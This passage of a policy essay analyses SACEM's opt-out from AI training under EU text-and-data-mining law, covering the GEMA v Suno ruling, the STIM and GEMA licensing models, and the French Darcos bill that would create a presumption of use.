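Suno argued that it had not used the songs in any way relevant to copyright law, and that if it had, exceptions allowed this, particularly the one for text and data mining. According to the law firm CMS, the court held that storing the songs in the model infringed the reproduction right and that giving them to users infringed the right of making them available. It also found that Suno had trained its model on the songs and had obtained some by stream-ripping, or saving permanent copies from a streaming service. The judgment, which is not yet final, requires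 Suno to stop using the works without consent, disclose information and pay damages.

If higher courts uphold this reasoning, SACEM's opt-out will matter less for songs that a model has memorised, meaning it can reproduce them closely. The memorised copy remains in the finished product after the analysis ends, so it is hard to justify as a copy for mining. For those songs at least, the ruling also contradicts Bonadio's view that a model contains only patterns. Stream-ripping may also take a developer outside the exception. On Szpunar's reading, as Cornelißen reports it, developers may not bypass technical protection measures to obtain training material, and those who do cannot rely on the absence of an opt-out.

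SACEM would still need a valid opt-out against a developer that copied songs from lawful, open websites and whose model does not reproduce them. This case is also the hardest to prove, because the model's output would provide little evidence that it was trained on the songs.

The Suno judgment is also useful to SACEM because its likely opponents are American. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* describes it as the first major European ruling that unlicensed training on music can infringe copyright even when it takes place outside the EU. The Munich court accepted jurisdiction over acts in the United States under a rule that only collecting societies can use, and only where there is a link to a German case. SACEM could not assume that a French court would do the same.

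### The case before the Court of Justice

*Like Company v Google* may not settle the exception's scope or the form an opt-out must take. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, claims that Google used its articles to train Gemini and to answer users' questions. The publisher relies on press publishers' special right over online uses, and confirmed at the hearing that it does not claim copyright in the articles (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

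Szpunar advises leaving the training questions unanswered partly because of that choice, since he does not regard training as an online use of a press publication. This reason would not apply to SACEM, which holds the ordinary reproduction right in songs. His other reason is the lack of evidence that Google had trained on the articles. SACEM could face the same problem if it could not show that a developer had copied its members' works.

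The judges of the Court of Justice of the European Union have begun deliberating, but the court has not announced a date for judgment. If they answer the training questions after all and agree with Szpunar that the exception generally covers training, other national courts facing similar questions will have to follow the ruling. SACEM would then need a valid opt-out in most disputes over training copies. If the judges decline to answer, a French court hearing a claim by SACEM could refer its own questions, including whether a society's statement on its website is an "appropriate manner" of reserving rights in songs that appear on thousands of other sites.

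## SACEM's demand for licences and what has come of it

Even if the opt-out is valid, songwriters will earn money from it only if AI developers decide they need to buy a licence from SACEM.

### How the opt-out is meant to lead to payment

If the opt-out is valid, a developer that wants to train on SACEM's songs has to tell SACEM which works it wants and for what product, and agree on terms. SACEM would collect the fee, deduct its costs and pay the rest to the members concerned. It is less clear whether SACEM could include the works of members who want no AI licence.

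A developer can also lawfully leave SACEM's songs out of its training data without paying anything. This limits what SACEM can charge, since no developer will pay more for the songs than they add to the value of its product. They might add little to a general chatbot, but they would add a lot to a generator of French pop.

A developer can also copy the songs without a licence. Suppose, with invented figures, that SACEM wants €1 million for a licence and that losing a lawsuit would cost the developer €4 million. The developer thinks SACEM has a 20% chance of proving the copying and, if it does, a 50% chance of persuading a court that the opt-out is valid. The risk of losing is then 10%, and the expected cost is €400,000. A developer that cared only about money would copy the songs, and would buy the licence only if it thought the risk of losing was above 25%.

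Secrecy about training data keeps that risk low. A songwriter who suspects that a developer copied her lyrics usually has only the model's output as evidence, and most songs never appear in it recognisably. The AI Act requires summaries of training data, but these list websites rather than songs. Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d’auteur* (2026), an automated summary of French press coverage, describes training sets as opaque and says creators struggle to prove that developers used their works.

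After a developer agreed to pay, secrecy about which songs it had copied would also make it hard for SACEM to divide the fee among its members. SACEM would have to use some other measure, such as how often people stream each song, and a hit that the developer never copied might then earn more than an obscure song that it did copy.

### The Goldmedia study

In its opt-out statement, SACEM had asked for transparency, and in January 2024 it took the demand to governments. With GEMA, it published a study of generative AI in music that the two societies had commissioned from Goldmedia, a German consultancy. Goldmedia analysed the market, interviewed experts and surveyed members of both societies, more than 15,000 of whom replied.

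According to GEMA's announcement, Goldmedia estimated in the study that 27% of music creators' revenue was at risk in the medium term. Members of the two societies would lose a total of €2.7 billion by 2028. Goldmedia also expected the market for generative AI in music to exceed $3 billion by 2028. GEMA's chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, spoke of a tenfold increase in revenue over the period, which implies revenue of around $300 million at the start.

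The announcement does not explain how Goldmedia derived the 27% from its market analysis, interviews and survey, so the figure is hard to check. "At risk" is also vague, since income at risk may never be lost. SACEM's collections reached a record in 2025, so a loss on this scale has not yet shown up in the total. The forecast could still be right, because collections might have grown faster without AI.

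The survey is better evidence of what members think. Of those who replied, 35% had used AI in their work (51% of those under 35), 64% thought its risks outweighed its opportunities, 71% feared it would stop music creators from making a living, and 95% wanted more transparency from AI companies. The two societies had about 300,000 members between them at the time, so roughly one in twenty answered, and members who were worried about AI may have been more likely to do so.

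The forecasts also suggest that licences would not make up for the losses. If developers paid a tenth of the $3 billion to songwriters and publishers, all the world's societies would share $300 million in 2028, while the predicted loss for SACEM's and GEMA's members alone averages roughly half a billion euros a year. Much of the threat comes from AI-generated songs competing with human ones on streaming services. A licence fee only partly compensates for that, and a generator trained entirely on other people's music would compete just as much without its developer owing SACEM anything.

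Rap-Veber used the study's publication to lobby on the AI Act, which the EU was then finalising. She urged the French and German governments not to block rules that would make developers of generative AI disclose more. She tied the opt-out to this aim, saying that SACEM hoped to use it to establish "a transparent and fair relationship" with developers. SACEM got part of what it wanted, because the Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but not the list of works that SACEM would need to bill them.

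### What STIM and GEMA sell

Two other societies have set a price for AI training. STIM, which represents songwriters and publishers in Sweden, launched a licence in September 2025 that lets AI companies use its repertoire. Its first customer was Songfox, a start-up whose users make songs with AI. Songwriters receive money for the training and a share of what the service later earns. STIM also requires software that traces the generated music back to the songs that influenced it, which gives the society a basis for dividing the money.

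GEMA launched PLAI by GEMA, a ready-made dataset for AI training, in 2026, shortly before the Munich judgment against Suno. According to GEMA, it contains around 178,000 sound files in more than 60 genres. Customers pay for the files, their metadata, and the rights in both the songs and the recordings. GEMA can select the files to suit each customer, and it promises every contributing rightholder a proportionate share.

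The first customer was Klangio, a company in Karlsruhe whose software turns recordings into sheet music. GEMA offers the dataset only to companies like Klangio, whose tools help musicians and produce output that does not compete with the music used for training. A company like Suno could not use it to build a song generator. GEMA treats licences for generative services as a separate matter, which it was pursuing in its lawsuit against Suno.

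STIM's licence is closer to what SACEM demanded in 2023, since it covers a service that generates songs. But Songfox would have much less reason to pay for it if the mining exception let it train on the same songs for free. GEMA provides Klangio with clean, labelled files in one package, with the record producers' consent included. No exception provides these, so Klangio might well have paid for them even if GEMA's opt-out had no effect.

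GEMA's approach also removes the problem of secrecy, at least for the files it supplies, because the society knows exactly what it has delivered. But the dataset is small, with fewer than one file for every ten of the more than two million rightholders GEMA represents. GEMA built it with five partners, including the production music companies Sonoton and Intervox, so its contents may be quite different from the hits that would be most useful for training a song generator.

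SACEM could join, since GEMA has invited other collecting societies to contribute. To create a similar product itself, SACEM would need record companies to take part.

### Advice from SACEM's supervisors

A commission linked to the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, supervises the country's collective management organisations. Its annual report, published on 2 December 2026, made ten recommendations for strengthening authors' and performers' rights (Satellifacts, *Cour des comptes*, 2026). In one of them, the commission advised seven societies of authors and performers, including SACEM, to set common principles for their first licences with AI companies (Loupia, *Les géants de l'IA paieront-ils les auteurs pour leurs œuvres ?*, 2026).

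The reference to first licences suggests that AI licensing was still new to the seven societies more than three years after SACEM opted out. It is unclear from the recommendation whether SACEM had by then signed a training licence of its own or taken a developer to court. Loupia also reports that generative AI companies mostly use protected works without permission or payment, so any existing licences were exceptions.

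The societies have a good economic reason to work together. A developer that wants a recorded song may need consent from SACEM, a performers' society and the label. Each can block the deal and has an incentive to ask for as much as it can get. If they set their prices separately, the total may exceed what the recording is worth to the developer, and nobody gets paid. Agreed principles, such as how to split a fee or what a developer must disclose, could reduce that risk.

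Common principles would also make it harder for a developer to sign a cheap deal with one society and use it as a benchmark for the rest. But the seven societies represent authors and performers, so the labels would still negotiate for themselves. Competition law may limit how closely the societies can coordinate on price. The principles would bind only the societies, so they could not make a developer negotiate if it would rather copy without permission.

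The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council on AI and digital policy, had reached a similar view of the law a week earlier. According to *IA et droit d'auteur* (Burnod, 2026), the council concluded in a note on creating a licensing market that the present rules do not provide both legal certainty for AI companies and effective protection for creators.

### The presumption of use

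The French Senate had already tried to address the problem of proof with a bill by Senator Laure Darcos, which would add an Article L. 331-4-1 to the Intellectual Property Code and create a presumption of use in civil disputes. Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) quotes most of the bill's single article. A rightholder would first have to produce some indication that made it plausible that a provider had used the work. This could come from how the provider developed or deployed its system, or from what the system generates. The court would then presume that use, and the provider would have to disprove it.

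Today SACEM would have to prove that a developer copied the lyrics of Camille, the SACEM member whose work appears on a licensed lyrics website. Under the bill, it might be enough to show that the developer's training summary lists that site, or that its chatbot produces lines very close to Camille's. The developer could respond with records showing that its crawler had skipped her page.

In the invented example above, suppose the presumption raised SACEM's chance of proving the copying from 20% to 80%. The developer's overall risk of losing would rise from 10% to 40%, and its expected cost from €400,000 to €1.6 million. The €1 million licence would then be cheaper, so the bill could lead to licences without many lawsuits.

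The presumption would address only whether a provider used a work. A provider that admits using one can still argue that the mining exception allowed it. Without a valid opt-out, SACEM might earn nothing even if it proved copying, at least for songs lawfully available online.

The Conseil d'État, which advises on draft legislation, gave a favourable opinion on the bill's principle on 19 March 2026, and the Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April. The National Assembly's culture committee then approved it without changes. The committee also held a round table on AI and culture on 27 May. The Assemblée nationale's *Protéger la création culturelle à l’heure de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) lists Rap-Veber among the speakers, along with the head of public affairs at Mistral, the best-known French AI developer.

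In June, deputies filed 110 amendments to the bill's one article, and the Assembly did not reach a vote. *Mistral, c'est la France, la France, c'est Mistral* (2026), an open letter in Journal du Net backed by the cultural sectors, attributes the great majority of them to Ensemble pour la République, the group led by Gabriel Attal. Rap-Veber called this obstruction, according to Le Fil IA. The number alone doesn't prove intent, but it was an effective way to stop a bill with only a few hours available, since 110 amendments take more than three and a half hours at two minutes each.

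The Socialist group put the bill back on the agenda for 19 November, a day reserved for the group's own proposals. The culture committee adopted a compromise amendment the day before, as Burnod reported, but the deputies ran out of time again and did not vote.

The Assembly has therefore neither passed nor rejected the bill. The Senate's vote still stands, but the bill needs a new place on the Assembly's agenda. If the deputies then adopt it with the compromise or any other change, it must go back to the Senate. Until both chambers agree on the same text, SACEM must prove copying in the ordinary way.

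### Mistral, Afnum and the rightholders' reply

Mistral and Afnum, a trade body for the digital industry, campaigned against the bill before the November sitting. Le Fil IA reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on LinkedIn that the bill would harm France's technological sovereignty, industrial competitiveness and defence capabilities. Atlantico's *Loi Darcos et IA* (2026) reports that Mensch also said the bill would affect where Mistral locates its operations.

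The wider industry warned that some AI models could leave France. Boero (2026), in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*, points out that the industry gave no example. The threat is more believable for investment than for products, because a company can build its next data centre in another country, but withdrawing a model from France means giving up its French customers. Moving the training abroad might not fully protect a company either, because the bill's presumption also covers indications from a system's deployment and output.

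Mensch would prefer a tax, though Le Fil IA gives no details of his idea. With a tax, nobody would need to prove which songs a developer had copied. France already has a comparable arrangement for private copying, under which buyers of blank storage media pay a levy that goes partly to authors. But for SACEM, a tax could replace the exclusive right it set out to restore in 2023. The legislature would set the amount, and SACEM could no longer refuse permission or negotiate terms with each company.

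Afnum's slogan was "négocier plutôt que plaider" (negotiate rather than litigate). SACEM has said since 2023 that it wants to negotiate, so the two sides disagree mainly about what would get developers to do so. The government was closer to Afnum, since it preferred negotiation to litigation and looked to changes in European rules. But a developer that can train without paying and with little risk of a lawsuit has no pressing reason to negotiate, and the opt-out alone has done little to change that.

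Alexandre Rudoni, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, made more detailed legal objections in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026). The bill lists resemblance between a protected work and a model's output as one example of an indication sufficient to trigger the presumption of use. Rudoni argues that works of the same genre or period nearly always resemble each other, so claimants could trigger the presumption almost at will. He predicts a French form of "copyright trolling", in which people bring weak claims to extract settlements.

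This is a fair warning about a loosely worded text, but the resemblance must also make the use plausible. Two love songs with the same four chords should not meet that test, but a verse that matches Camille's almost word for word probably would. The outcome would depend largely on how strictly judges applied the test.

Rudoni also says that providers would have the impossible task of proving that a particular work was not used among billions of parameters. This confuses the trained model with its training data. Nobody can read a song title off a model's parameters, but a provider that has kept its training set can search it for a line of lyrics. The objection is much stronger for a provider that has destroyed its copies, as French law now requires after mining. Midy's amendment would remove most of that difficulty by letting miners keep copies as evidence.

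He also asks why a presumption is needed if a court can appoint an expert to inspect a provider's systems, an option the Conseil d'État mentioned. A claimant can already request such an inspection. That might suit SACEM, which can afford a long case, but it would do little for an individual songwriter. It also would not help if the provider had kept no records, because the expert would find nothing and the claimant would still bear the burden of proof.

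The rightholders' response to Mistral was mainly about sovereignty. In May, 81 cultural organisations complained of "pillage généralisé" (widespread looting) and denied that sacrificing intellectual property was an act of sovereignty. The open letter of 11 November returned to this argument after Attal, a candidate in the 2027 presidential election, visited Mistral and declared his support for the company. The letter rejected any choice between technological and cultural power, and said that AI companies use works without permission or payment to train models whose output competes with those works.

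The letter also cited figures from Bpifrance, the public investment bank, that credit the cultural and creative industries with €143 billion of value added and 1.7 million jobs. Those figures cover the whole sector. The letter gives no precise estimate of how much of it AI training endangers, just as Mensch gives none of what the bill would cost Mistral.
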